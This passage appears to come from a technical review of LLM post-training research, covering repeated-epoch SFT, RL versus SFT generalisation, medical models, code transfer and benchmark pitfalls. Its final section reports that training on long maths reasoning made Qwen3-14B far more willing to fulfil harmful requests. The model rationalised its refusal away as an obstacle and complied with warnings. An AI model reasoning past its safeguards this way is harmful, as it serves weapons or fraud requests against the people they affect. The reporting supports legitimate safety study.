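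Olmo3-7B scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 after 16 training passes on long solutions with wrong final answers, compared with 37.3% for correct ones. This may be because a wrong solution can still teach a model to finish a long chain of reasoning. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest instead that the wrong solutions came from harder problems, which may be more useful to train on.

The gains stopped at about the time the models had memorised their training data. After 16 passes, each model's top prediction matched at least 97% of the tokens in the training solutions. Kopiczko and colleagues recommend using this match rate to decide when to stop training. The rule would stop slightly late for Qwen3-4B, which did best at eight passes, with 96% of tokens matched. Both Qwen3 models got worse with further repetition, but the runs with more passes also used fewer examples, so memorisation may not be the cause.

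Loss on held-out examples rose with repetition while test accuracy improved, as Cobbe and colleagues had seen on GSM8K. Olmo3-7B also lost less general knowledge when trained repeatedly on 200 examples than when trained on a larger set for the same number of updates.

### When training goes too far

Ren and colleagues then tried to make Qwen3-14B overfit. They first doubled the number of passes, then also kept the learning rate constant instead of gradually lowering it towards zero as usual, and finally doubled that constant rate.

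| Schedule | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 passes, falling rate | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| 16 passes, falling rate | 95.5 | 68.7 | 58.0 | 63.3 | 65.6 |
| 16 passes, constant rate | 94.9 | 64.7 | 54.7 | 62.3 | 60.9 |
| 16 passes, constant double rate | 90.7 | 37.0 | 30.9 | 49.7 | 49.5 |

Training for sixteen passes over the data did little harm when the learning rate fell during training. Serious losses appeared only when the rate was both high and constant. In that run, the coding score peaked at 51.3% after four passes and ended at 30.9%, below the base model's 37.5%.

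MATH-500 scores gave little warning of this, ending only three points below their peak while coding fell by 20. Answer length wasn't a dependable warning either. Answers became longer again at some late checkpoints, but after 14 passes the failing model's answers to programming problems averaged 13,100 tokens, close to the 12,500 of the normally trained model, which solved far more problems (55.1% against 34.8%). Length seems more useful for recognising the early dip than for detecting overfitting.

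Longer training can do harm sooner when the task is narrower. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models on 5,000 examples from each of four business tasks, labelled security, leasing, support and docs. Held-out loss was lowest after about two passes, but task scores held steady or rose through eight. Instruction following declined in about half the cases. For Qwen3-8B trained on the support task, the IFEval score fell from 73% after two passes to 34% after eight.

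The models also started with higher scores, so their scores could fall further. Those with 8 billion parameters scored 78% on IFEval before training, whereas the Qwen3-8B base model that Ren and colleagues used scored 55%, even under a more lenient scoring rule. Part of the damage may come from the learning rate. In a single trial of eight passes, the IFEval score was 39% with a falling rate and 15% with a constant one.

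O'Neill and colleagues recommend adding new examples instead of repeating old ones. Replacing two passes over 5,000 examples with one pass over 10,000 reduced the held-out loss. This result may be compatible with Kopiczko and colleagues' findings, though the two appear opposite, because held-out loss got worse in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments as accuracy improved. The decline in instruction following is a stronger argument for fewer passes.

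### Why the results differ

Solution length explains much of the disagreement. A model trained on long chains of thought has to learn to end them, which accounts for much of its recovery. GSM8K solutions are a few lines long, so Gemma2 did not have this difficulty and had less to gain from further training.

But short solutions don't by themselves cause a late decline. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on only the closing summaries of their solutions. Between half a pass and eight passes through the data, its score rose from 80.5% to 82.4% on MATH-500 and from 66.8% to 71.7% on IFEval.

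The narrow range of GSM8K is a more likely cause of Gemma2's decline. Its training problems are all single grade-school questions, and the chained test uses a different format. Similarly, when Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on problems with one added clause, the model got worse at problems with two.

The knights-and-knaves puzzles complicate this explanation. They are at least as narrow as GSM8K, yet Llama3-8B failed a smaller share of altered puzzles as training continued. The difference may be that altered puzzles keep the form of the training puzzles, whereas chained problems differ in form from the single problems used in training. Long training on a narrow set may therefore make a model more robust to changes within the familiar format but less robust to changes of format. No experiment has tested this directly.

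The tests also measured different things. Ren and colleagues measured transfer to other subjects but not accuracy on altered mathematics problems. Hosseini and colleagues did not test their fine-tuned Gemma2 on other subjects. A model could therefore improve in science and get worse at chained arithmetic during the same training run.

This makes it hard to choose a checkpoint using the usual measures. Choosing by GSM8K score would have favoured Gemma2's last checkpoint, which was worse than an earlier one on chained problems. Using held-out loss to decide when to stop would have ended the training on long solutions too early. A developer who wants a robust model needs to test several checkpoints on altered problems, including kinds of alteration absent from the training data.

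## Does reinforcement learning generalise better than supervised fine-tuning?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often did as well as reinforcement learning (RL) when researchers changed the training conditions used in the best-known comparisons. In those comparisons, the SFT models had a single fixed prompt, short training or solutions very unlike the ones they would write themselves. Many researchers still hold that RL gives a model skills it can use on new tasks, while SFT mostly leads it to memorise. Hardly any of these experiments used altered mathematics problems, so they are better evidence about transfer to other tasks than about robustness.

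### Learning from the model's own attempts

In RL, unlike SFT, the model writes its own solutions, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Most of the studies below used a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each problem, the current version of the model writes a group of attempts, often 8 or 16. A program gives attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$, typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and compares it with the rest of the group:

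$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of attempts and $A_i$ is the advantage of attempt $i$. If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lowers it for those in the wrong ones, with a limit on the size of each update. The updated model then writes new attempts. If all eight attempts are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

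The model can therefore learn only from text that it is already fairly likely to write, so its outputs tend to stay close to those of the base model. This should help preserve abilities that the training problems don't use. SFT can force much larger changes, because the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability produce the largest updates. However, RL can't improve the model on a task where every attempt fails, whereas a developer using SFT can supply a correct solution.

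### New rules for a card game

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open Meta model that accepts text and images, on two tasks and then tested it under different rules. In the first task, the model has to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With a jack, an 8, a 4 and a 2, for example, 10 + 8 + 4 + 2 makes 24 in training. In the test, the same sum comes to 25, so the model needs another solution, such as (11 − 8) × 4 × 2.

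The second task was to follow directions through city streets. In training, the model gave its moves as compass directions, such as "northeast", but in the test it had to use commands such as "left" and "slightly right".

Chu and colleagues first gave every model some SFT so that it would answer in the required format, then trained it further with either SFT or RL under the original rules. The table shows the percentage of successes under the new rules. For navigation, it shows the percentage of individual steps that were correct.

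| Task | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, shown in images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, shown in images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The harm from SFT is clearer than the benefit of RL. After RL, the model still failed 85% of the card problems under the new rule. The models could revise their answers after feedback from a checking program. Chu and colleagues found that RL generalised better when training allowed more revisions, so part of RL's advantage may depend on that feedback.

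The 1.3% in navigation is suspiciously low. There are so few turning commands that guessing among them should score higher, so the model may still have been answering in compass directions.

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested for this kind of error. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban training prompts always labelled the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". When a new prompt renamed them 1, 2, 3 and 4, both models' scores fell from over 90% to zero.

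The researchers then kept the new prompt but scored the answers by the old names. Success rates returned to 93% for Qwen and 90% for Llama. The models could still solve the puzzles, but they ignored the instruction about how to answer. Llama behaved the same way in the card game. It solved 71% of ordinary problems. When face cards counted as 5, it solved none, but it scored 68% under the old rule. Qwen scored 23% under the new rule and only 1% under the old one, so ignored instructions don't explain all its failures.

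Lin and colleagues attribute the problem to a training prompt that never changes, because a model can lower its loss without using the part of the prompt that is always the same. They named the four moves with random words in each Sokoban example, explained what each word meant, and varied the value of the face cards. They also tried adding worked reasoning to the training answers. The table shows Qwen's results in per cent.

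| Training | Sokoban, usual names | Sokoban, numbers as names | Sokoban, larger grid, two boxes | Cards, usual rule | Cards, face cards 11 to 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only, fixed prompt | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT, answers only, varied prompts | 91 | 89 | 9 | 78 | 7 | 1 |
| SFT, worked reasoning, fixed prompt | 100 | 80 | 28 | 95 | 86 | 26 |
| SFT, worked reasoning, varied prompts | 100 | 98 | 40 | 96 | 89 | 29 |
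| RL after brief SFT | 90 | 69 | 10 | 93 | 80 | 22 |

Varied prompts solved the problem of renamed moves but not the card test that Chu and colleagues used. When face cards counted as 5, varied prompts raised Qwen's success from 23% to 71%, so it had learned to follow the rule. It still couldn't handle numbers above 10, which were absent from its training data. Adding worked reasoning to the training examples fixed most of that. The RL models also write out their reasoning, so comparing them with SFT on bare answers doesn't separate the effect of RL from the effect of written reasoning.

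These results don't show that SFT can succeed without RL, because the worked reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained with RL on the same task. The SFT models therefore learned from solutions that RL had helped to find. Some of the RL runs were also weak. Llama solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles after RL, compared with 99% after SFT on worked reasoning. The researchers chose checkpoints by their average score on these same tests, so the reported scores are higher than a developer could expect without access to the tests.

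### Training on mathematics, testing on everything else

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, moved the question to realistic training. They audited more than 20 open models and calculated a transferability index for each:

$$\mathrm{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

Each $\Delta R$ is the model's average relative gain over its starting model on one group of tests. The index is positive if a model that improved at mathematics also improved on the other group of tests. On general tasks, such as conversation and following instructions, all nine SFT models in the main comparison had a negative index and four of the five RL models had a positive one.

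The two groups had different starting points, though. Seven of the nine SFT models began as instruction-tuned models, which already had conversational skills to lose. All the RL models began as base models, which had more room to improve. A fairer comparison is between two models trained from the same base model on the same data set. The index on general tasks was −56.6 for the SFT model and +38.9 for the RL model.

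Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on 47,000 mathematics problems, either by SFT on long solutions from Qwen3-32B or by RL with only the final answers. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Before | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
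| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The two methods gave similar results in mathematics, science and planning. In programming and on the four general tests, the model's scores fell after SFT and rose after RL. The individual scores are more reliable than the published summaries. Huan and colleagues report an average of 60.0% for RL on the four tests of non-mathematical reasoning, but the individual scores average 51.0%, so RL's lead over SFT is about six points instead of fifteen.

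The index can mislead as well, because a test with a very low starting score dominates the relative gains. Here that test is ACPBench. Calculated from the scores in the table and the two remaining mathematics tests, the index for other reasoning is about 86 for SFT and 84 for RL, although SFT made the model worse at programming. (The paper gives 69 and 80.)

Ren and colleagues later compared the two methods on the same base model and found nearly the opposite. Both methods used the same mathematics problems, batch size, length limit and number of updates. SFT scored 66.0% on AIME 2024 and RL scored 19.7%. SFT also led in programming (55.1% to 44.0%), science (63.3% to 51.2%) and following instructions (68.9% to 65.9%). A second RL run, which rewarded correct formatting even when the answer was wrong, did slightly better than SFT at following instructions (69.7%) but worse in mathematics.

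Each study seems to have paired a good run of one method with a poor run of the other. In Ren and colleagues' study, RL barely raised the AIME score from its starting point of 14.7%, while Huan and colleagues reached 55.7% with RL. But Huan and colleagues ran SFT for only one and a half passes over the data, early enough that the temporary dip in instruction following could have lowered the scores. Ren and colleagues don't claim a general advantage for SFT, and they note that they did not match total compute and that RL is sensitive to reward design.

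### How far the models drift

If RL preserves other abilities by keeping the model close to its base, the difference should be measurable. Huan and colleagues compared next-token probabilities before and after training, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign identical probabilities. On MATH-500 it was 0.372 after SFT and 0.084 after RL, and on IFEval it was 0.283 and 0.019. (The SFT model in this comparison had trained on shorter solutions than the one in the table.)

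They also checked how the base model would have ranked each token that a trained model wrote. The average change in rank was 10.6 places for SFT and 0.98 for RL. In one example, a resignation email, the rank changed for 158 tokens after SFT, including "Wait" and "Alternatively", and for 14 after RL. The SFT model had evidently carried patterns from mathematics into a task that didn't need them. These counts also depend on length, since a longer answer contains more tokens that can change.

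Drift doesn't fully explain the difference between SFT and RL. On the general tests, where their scores differed most, a third measure, the shift in the model's internal activations, was almost equal, at 38.2 after SFT on long solutions and 36.9 after RL. When Lin and colleagues added a penalty to SFT for moving away from the base model, performance under new instructions improved, but by less than it did with varied prompts. The penalty also sometimes reduced success on harder puzzles.

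The ICML 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* no longer attributes transfer to RL itself. It attributes transfer to on-policy training, meaning training on the model's own attempts, "regardless of whether the training signal comes from RL or supervised learning". A developer might then get much of the benefit from ordinary SFT on the model's own solutions, selected by rejection sampling. But this doesn't guarantee robustness. Hosseini and colleagues trained Gemma2 this way, and it still got worse at chained problems.

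### Did SFT simply get less data?

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that earlier comparisons gave SFT too little data as well as the wrong kind. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with RL on a public set of competition-style mathematics problems. For SFT, they collected one correct solution per problem from either a teacher model, Qwen3-14B, or the RL-trained model. Solutions from the RL-trained model aren't strictly on-policy, because RL had already changed the model that wrote them, but their style should be close to the base model's.

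The table shows some of the results in per cent. BBH is a collection of varied reasoning tasks, and C-Eval consists of Chinese exam questions.

| Training | MATH-500 | ACPBench | BBH | C-Eval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 23.3 | 10.9 | 40.1 | 9.2 |
| RL | 74.8 | 50.1 | 42.9 | 43.6 | 45.7 |
| SFT, teacher's solutions | 75.0 | 45.3 | 42.1 | 36.5 | 1.1 |
| SFT, RL-trained model's solutions | 74.8 | 58.0 | 33.8 | 42.4 | 19.4 |
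| SFT, 70% RL-trained model, 30% teacher | 76.2 | 53.4 | 37.3 | 47.8 | 21.3 |

All the methods performed about equally well at mathematics. On the average of 12 other tasks, RL scored highest, followed by SFT on the mixture. SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions gave better results than SFT on the teacher's, even though the teacher is the stronger model. This supports the on-policy explanation, but the mixture's success suggests that some variety helps too.

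Hou and colleagues then turned to quantity. During RL, the model had written eight attempts at each problem, while SFT used only one solution. They enlarged the SFT data in two steps:

- With about 39,000 solutions, the same number as the correct attempts in RL, SFT came close to RL on the other tasks.
- With another 98,000 or so attempts that had wrong final answers, about 138,000 in total, SFT did as well as RL or better. Wrong attempts often contain useful steps, as earlier experiments with flawed solutions also suggest.

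SFT beat RL on average when 90% of the 138,000 attempts came from the RL-trained model and 10% from the teacher. The researchers also checked the amount of computing and report that the results support their conclusion about data size.

The number of attempts was the same, but their quality differed because RL learned from the attempts of a model that was still improving, whereas SFT could copy the finished model. The best SFT result therefore depended on an earlier round of RL, as it did for Lin and colleagues. This result shows that imitation can pass on what RL achieved, which is useful to a developer with access to an RL-trained model.

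To explain why more attempts help, Hou and colleagues had Qwen3-32B label the solution methods in the training data. It found 138, many of them rare. Larger data sets contained more of the rare methods. On MMLU-Pro, models trained on those sets used the rare methods more often, with more correct answers. The researchers also showed mathematically that, in a highly simplified language model, RL learns every correct method equally, while SFT can fail on new problems that need a method rare in its data. They assumed that RL takes every possible answer into account, but with only eight attempts per problem, real RL may never sample a rare method either.

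### Lost ability or lost formatting?

The model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, probably because the scoring program could not read its answers or they ended before reaching a choice. Lack of knowledge is a less likely explanation, since random guessing would score about 10% on questions with up to ten options, and the same model solved 75.0% of MATH-500.

Other measurements are consistent with this. Hou and colleagues measured only 9.2% on MMLU-Pro for Qwen2.5-7B before any training, but Ren and colleagues measured 34.8% for the same base model. Ren and colleagues also found that SFT on a larger model's long solutions raised MMLU-Pro scores in all five models they compared.

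HaluEval results show a similar contrast. Its questions ask whether a text contains invented information, so guessing should score about 50%. Huan and colleagues recorded 2.3% for Qwen3-14B after SFT. Ren and colleagues recorded 72.8% after similar training, and 75.2% after a single pass through the training data, so short training doesn't explain the 2.3% score.

Formatting can also exaggerate the benefits of RL. Hou and colleagues report that RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU-Pro from 9.2% to 45.7%, a gain of 36.5 points. Ren and colleagues measured the base model at 34.8%, which would make the gain about 11 points. RL improved the average over 12 tasks by ten points, and about eight of those came from MMLU-Pro, BBH and ACPBench, where the base model scored very low.

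A model that no longer answers in the requested format is less useful, even if it has kept its knowledge. A few well-formatted examples might fix the format, while restoring lost knowledge would take much more training. Researchers could distinguish these problems by reporting how many answers their scoring program could read and how many of those were correct.

### A new contest

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested released models under uniform conditions and concluded, contrary to the usual claim, that supervised fine-tuning generalises better than reinforcement learning. They compared scores on AIME 2024, which many developers had used to measure progress, with scores on the newer AIME 2025. The table shows average scores over ten runs, in per cent.

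| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base model | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | RL from Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28.0 | 8.8 |
| LIMR | RL from Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30.7 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base model | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | RL from Qwen2.5-7B | 19.7 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 12.3 | 7.3 |
| s1.1 | SFT from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 19.0 | 21.0 |
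| OpenThinker | SFT from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30.5 | 26.0 |

The 2025 contest was harder for most models, so the sign of overfitting is losing the gain over the base model, not merely scoring lower. Oat-Zero and LIMR gained 7 and 10 points over their base model on the older contest but nothing on the newer one, while the gains of the two SFT models held up. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that RL methods overfit easily and that SFT generalises better.

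Open Reasoner Zero is a clear exception, gaining nearly 16 points on each contest. So is DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter RL model that gained about eight points on both. SFT models can overfit too. The second version of OpenThinker scored 53.0% on AIME 2024, far above the first, but fell from 88.3% to 81.6% on MATH-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect that its developers chose data to suit particular tests.

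The comparison also favours SFT in one respect, because s1.1 and OpenThinker learned from the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, whereas the RL models had only their own attempts to learn from.

### Altered problems

None of these studies compares RL with SFT on altered versions of familiar mathematics problems. The card game and Sokoban experiments come closest, because Chu and Lin and their colleagues changed the rules or wording of a task the model had practised. Huan, Hou and Ren and their colleagues tested transfer to other subjects, and Hochlehnert and colleagues tested new problems of a familiar kind. Math-Shepherd was trained with RL but still did much worse on newly written grade-school problems, which weakly suggests that RL doesn't guarantee robustness.

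Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Matching*, did use altered problems, but to compare different SFT losses. The ordinary loss takes no account of the model's preferences among tokens other than the one in the training text. Their method adds a penalty when those preferences weaken. For two likely alternatives $i$ and $j$, of which the base model prefers $i$, the penalty is

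$$\max\!\left(0,\; \log\frac{p_{\text{base}}(i)}{p_{\text{base}}(j)} - \log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(i)}{p_{\text{new}}(j)}\right)$$

If the base model gives one word twice the probability of another and the new model gives it only 1.5 times the probability, the penalty is 0.29. If the new model gives it three times the probability, the penalty is zero. The method penalises narrowing the base model's probability gaps between words, but not widening them. An older variant penalises departures in either direction from the base model's probabilities for the most likely alternatives.

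The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-4B on general conversations and tested it on a small version of GSM-Plus. A strict grader required a particular answer format, and a flexible one searched the response for the answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Strict grader | Flexible grader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 60.2 |
| Ordinary SFT loss | 45.6 | 43.8 |
| Penalty for any departure | 57.9 | 59.1 |
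| Penalty for weakened preferences | 58.8 | 59.9 |

The model trained with the new loss scored seven points higher than the base model under the strict grader but the same under the flexible one, so the improvement seems to be in formatting. The new loss did prevent nearly all of the 16-point fall that ordinary SFT caused. These figures come from a single training run on conversations instead of mathematics. There is also no matching GSM8K score, so we can't tell whether the model lost a smaller share of its accuracy on altered problems or was simply better at all problems.

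## What happens outside mathematics?

Specialised training has improved medical models much less than mathematics models, and it hasn't made medical models noticeably more robust to rewording. In programming, researchers disagree about whether training on one subject helps with another. Training on mathematics can also make a model much more likely to fulfil harmful requests.

### Medical models and their base models

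*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compares ten open medical models with the general models they came from. The medical models have 7 to 70 billion parameters and are based on versions of LLaMA-2, Llama 3 and Mistral. Most developers continued pretraining on medical text, such as research articles. A few models, including three called Med42, were also trained on medical questions and conversations, which is closer to SFT.

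The tests included 13 sets of questions about medical knowledge, mostly from exams. Another eight had questions about clinical notes, such as whether a patient's record shows diabetes or what an abbreviation stands for.

Jeong and colleagues chose the prompt for each model separately. For most models, they tried 11 layouts with 10 sets of three solved examples and kept the combination that worked best on a separate set of questions. To allow for chance, they resampled the test questions 10,000 times and recalculated the difference between the two models each time. They counted a win or a loss only if the middle 95% of these differences lay entirely on one side of zero, and called everything else a tie.

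The table shows how often the medical model beat, tied with or lost to its base model. For the last two rows, Jeong and colleagues first fine-tuned both models on training questions from the same test.

| Questions | Condition | Comparisons | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | No examples | 89 | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | Three examples | 89 | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
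| Clinical notes | No examples | 75 | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | Three examples | 30 | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Medical knowledge | Both fine-tuned | 26 | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes | Both fine-tuned | 75 | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

Without fine-tuning on the test's own training questions, the medical models lost more often than they won. Some of these losses were probably failures to answer in the required form. When the researchers restricted the models to the answer letters, losses on medical knowledge with three examples fell from 38.2% to 14.6%. Wins stayed about the same (11.2%), so formatting problems were not hiding a large benefit.

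Some of the gains also seem to come from giving answers in a usable form. On clinical notes, Clinical-Camel-70B beat its base model, LLaMA-2-70B, on seven of eight datasets when the prompt had no examples. Only three of the datasets were short enough to test with three examples in the prompt. Clinical-Camel-70B beat the base model on none of those three, though it must have done so on at least two of them without examples. LLaMA-2-70B had no instruction tuning and may often have failed to give a usable answer until it had examples to follow.

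After fine-tuning on the test's training questions, the medical models won 14 of 26 comparisons on medical knowledge and lost none, but the average gain was only 1.6 percentage points. On clinical notes, nearly every comparison was a tie.

Jeong and colleagues suggest that general models may already know much of the medicine in these tests. The models' pretraining text may even include the same articles. The contrast with mathematics may also reflect a difference in training, because the mathematics models practised on worked solutions to problems much like those in the test. The medical study is therefore only indirect evidence about what SFT can do in medicine.

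It is stronger evidence of how easily such comparisons can mislead. When both models used the medical model's best prompt and any difference in accuracy counted as a win, the medical models' share of wins on medical knowledge without examples rose from 9.0% to 74.2%. The choice of prompt alone reversed the result for Clinical-Camel-70B. With three examples, it won 54.5% of the medical knowledge comparisons and lost none when both models used a prompt chosen to suit it, but won none and lost 36.4% when each model used its own best prompt. On one of the tests, the two models' best prompts differed mainly in the choice of solved examples and the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer".

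### Reworded medical questions

Jeong and colleagues measured accuracy but not robustness. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to reword 200 multiple-choice questions from two medical tests, MedQA and DiagnosisQA, in ten ways each. Some versions expanded abbreviations or changed active sentences to passive, and others replaced clinical terms with everyday language.

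A rewording can easily change the medical facts, for example by dropping a "not". The researchers therefore used three models trained to classify whether one text implies another, and kept a rewording only if at least two of them classified it and the original as implying each other. Two language models and a clinician then reviewed the remaining rewordings, leaving 1,761 of the 2,000.

Alkaeed and colleagues compared seven medical models with general models of the same family and size, from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how often each model changed its answer when a question was reworded. Both groups changed their answers on up to 17% of the rewordings. Only one of the 14 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and in that one the medical model changed its answers more often. On MedQA, MedQwen2.5-7B changed 13% of its answers and Qwen2.5-7B changed 7%.

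That one result could easily be due to chance. If the models don't really differ, 14 independent tests would produce at least one significant result about half the time. But with only 100 questions from each source, the study could also have missed real differences of several points.

The pairs are not perfectly matched. MedQwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-3B have identical accuracy and average confidence on both tests, which suggests that the medical training changed very little. BioMistral's developers started from an earlier version of Mistral than the one it is compared with. The researchers also compressed the models to save memory, and for LLaMA-3.1-8B this alone raised the share of changed answers on DiagnosisQA from 3% to 7%. That increase is larger than most of the differences between medical and general models.

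In at least one pair, a large gain in accuracy came without a clear gain in stability. The biomedical version of Qwen3-8B scored 72% on the original MedQA questions, compared with 56% for the general version, but it changed its answers slightly more often. A model can also be stable but inaccurate, since one that always chose option A would never change its answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B got only 29% of the MedQA questions right, not far above the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Yet at least one rewording changed whether its answer was correct on only 15% of the questions, the smallest share of any model.

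Rewording barely affected accuracy on GSM-Plus, which is compatible with the medical results. Accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, if about as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Those changes would still matter to a patient, who would want the same answer after describing the same symptoms in different words.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) also reports that medical models have limited robustness to small changes in wording. Neither study suggests that medical training reliably protects against such changes.

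### Programming

Computers can check answers in programming, as in mathematics, by running the program on test cases. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on long programming solutions, it improved at programming, mathematics, graduate-level science questions (from 41.8% to 62.5%) and following instructions (from 64.2% to 73.7%). It followed instructions better than after training on mathematics. Specialised training doesn't have to damage general abilities, although Huan and colleagues saw such losses after SFT on mathematics.

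In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) found almost no transfer between mathematics and programming. They trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on either 3.2 million mathematics examples or 2.6 million programming examples. Some models started from the pretrained weights of Qwen2.5, while others had the same design but started from random weights. The table shows the results for the largest models, in per cent.

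| Starting point | Trained on maths: MATH-500 | Trained on maths: LiveCodeBench | Trained on code: MATH-500 | Trained on code: LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 79.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 51.0 |
| Pretrained weights | 92.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 60.3 |

Models can evidently learn a lot of mathematics or programming from SFT alone if they have enough training data, which here was about 100 billion tokens per model. Memorized answers can't fully explain the mathematics results, because the model that started from random weights solved 25.3% of the problems in a November 2025 contest, held several months after the training data came out. The pretrained model solved 40.3%.

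In the other subject, no model of any size solved more than 0.4% of the problems on average. This includes the fully pretrained models, so a lack of pretraining can't be the whole explanation. Hassid and colleagues conclude that training on one kind of problem is not enough for reasoning to generalise.

But answer format may explain part of the failure. Before SFT, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 13.6% on MATH-500 when the grader required the final answer in a box, and 56.5% when a more lenient grader searched the whole response. After training on code, it scored 0.1% with the strict grader. The model may have answered in the form it had practised, as the Sokoban models did when they kept using the old names for moves. It seems unlikely that it forgot nearly all its mathematics, since many programming problems require mathematics. Lenient grading could help settle this, but Hassid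 and colleagues report lenient scores only for the models before SFT.

The amount of training may also help explain why Ren and colleagues found so much transfer and Hassid and colleagues so little. Ren and colleagues' training runs used at most about 3 billion tokens, less than a thirtieth as many as Hassid and colleagues used, and a peak learning rate one-sixth as high. A model trained for much longer on answers of one form may become less able to produce others.

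Both studies used standard programming tests, so their results are evidence about transfer but not robustness. Testing robustness would mean rewording a specification or adding an irrelevant requirement, then checking whether the model's program still works.

### Harmful requests

Ren and colleagues also tested whether training on mathematics changes how a model responds to harmful requests. They used the 300 requests in HEx-PHI, which cover subjects such as weapons, fraud and misuse of computers. GPT-4.1 rated each final answer from 1 to 5, and they counted a request as successful only if the answer scored 5, meaning the model fully complied.

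The table compares Qwen3-14B before training with the versions trained on the long mathematics solutions and on only the closing summaries of those solutions (the "short solutions" below). It also shows how often the responses contained rationalising language and how a separate scoring model rated the answers to ordinary open-ended requests (higher is better).

| Training | Harmful requests that succeeded | Responses with rationalising language | Score on ordinary requests |
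|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 6.3% | 0.53 |
| Short solutions | 23.3% | 31.0% | 2.11 |
| Long solutions | 53.7% | 67.3% | 1.42 |

Training on the short solutions raised the success rate of harmful requests by 3.3 points, which is only ten requests and could be chance. Training on the long solutions raised it by almost 34 points. For Qwen3-8B and InternLM2.5-20B, the rise was also much larger after training on the long solutions.

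The two training sets differ only in the exploratory reasoning, so the mathematics can't explain this contrast. Ren and colleagues suggest that this reasoning teaches a model to keep looking for ways around obstacles, and that the model then treats its own tendency to refuse as another obstacle. In their examples, the base model often refused briefly. After training on long solutions, the model first noted the risks, then reasoned its way to an acceptable purpose for the request, such as education, and finally complied with some warnings.

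The model trained on short solutions gave the best answers to ordinary requests, yet harmful requests succeeded only slightly more often than before training. This counts against another possible explanation, that training made the model better at answering all requests, including harmful ones.

The figures for rationalising language are less conclusive. A program flagged a response if it contained more than two telltale expressions, such as an educational framing or a legal caveat. Longer responses have more room for such expressions, and the model's answers to ordinary requests grew from an average of 500 tokens to about 3,300 after training on long solutions. The model trained on short solutions rationalised far more often than the base model but did not become much more compliant, so rationalising language doesn't always lead to harmful answers.

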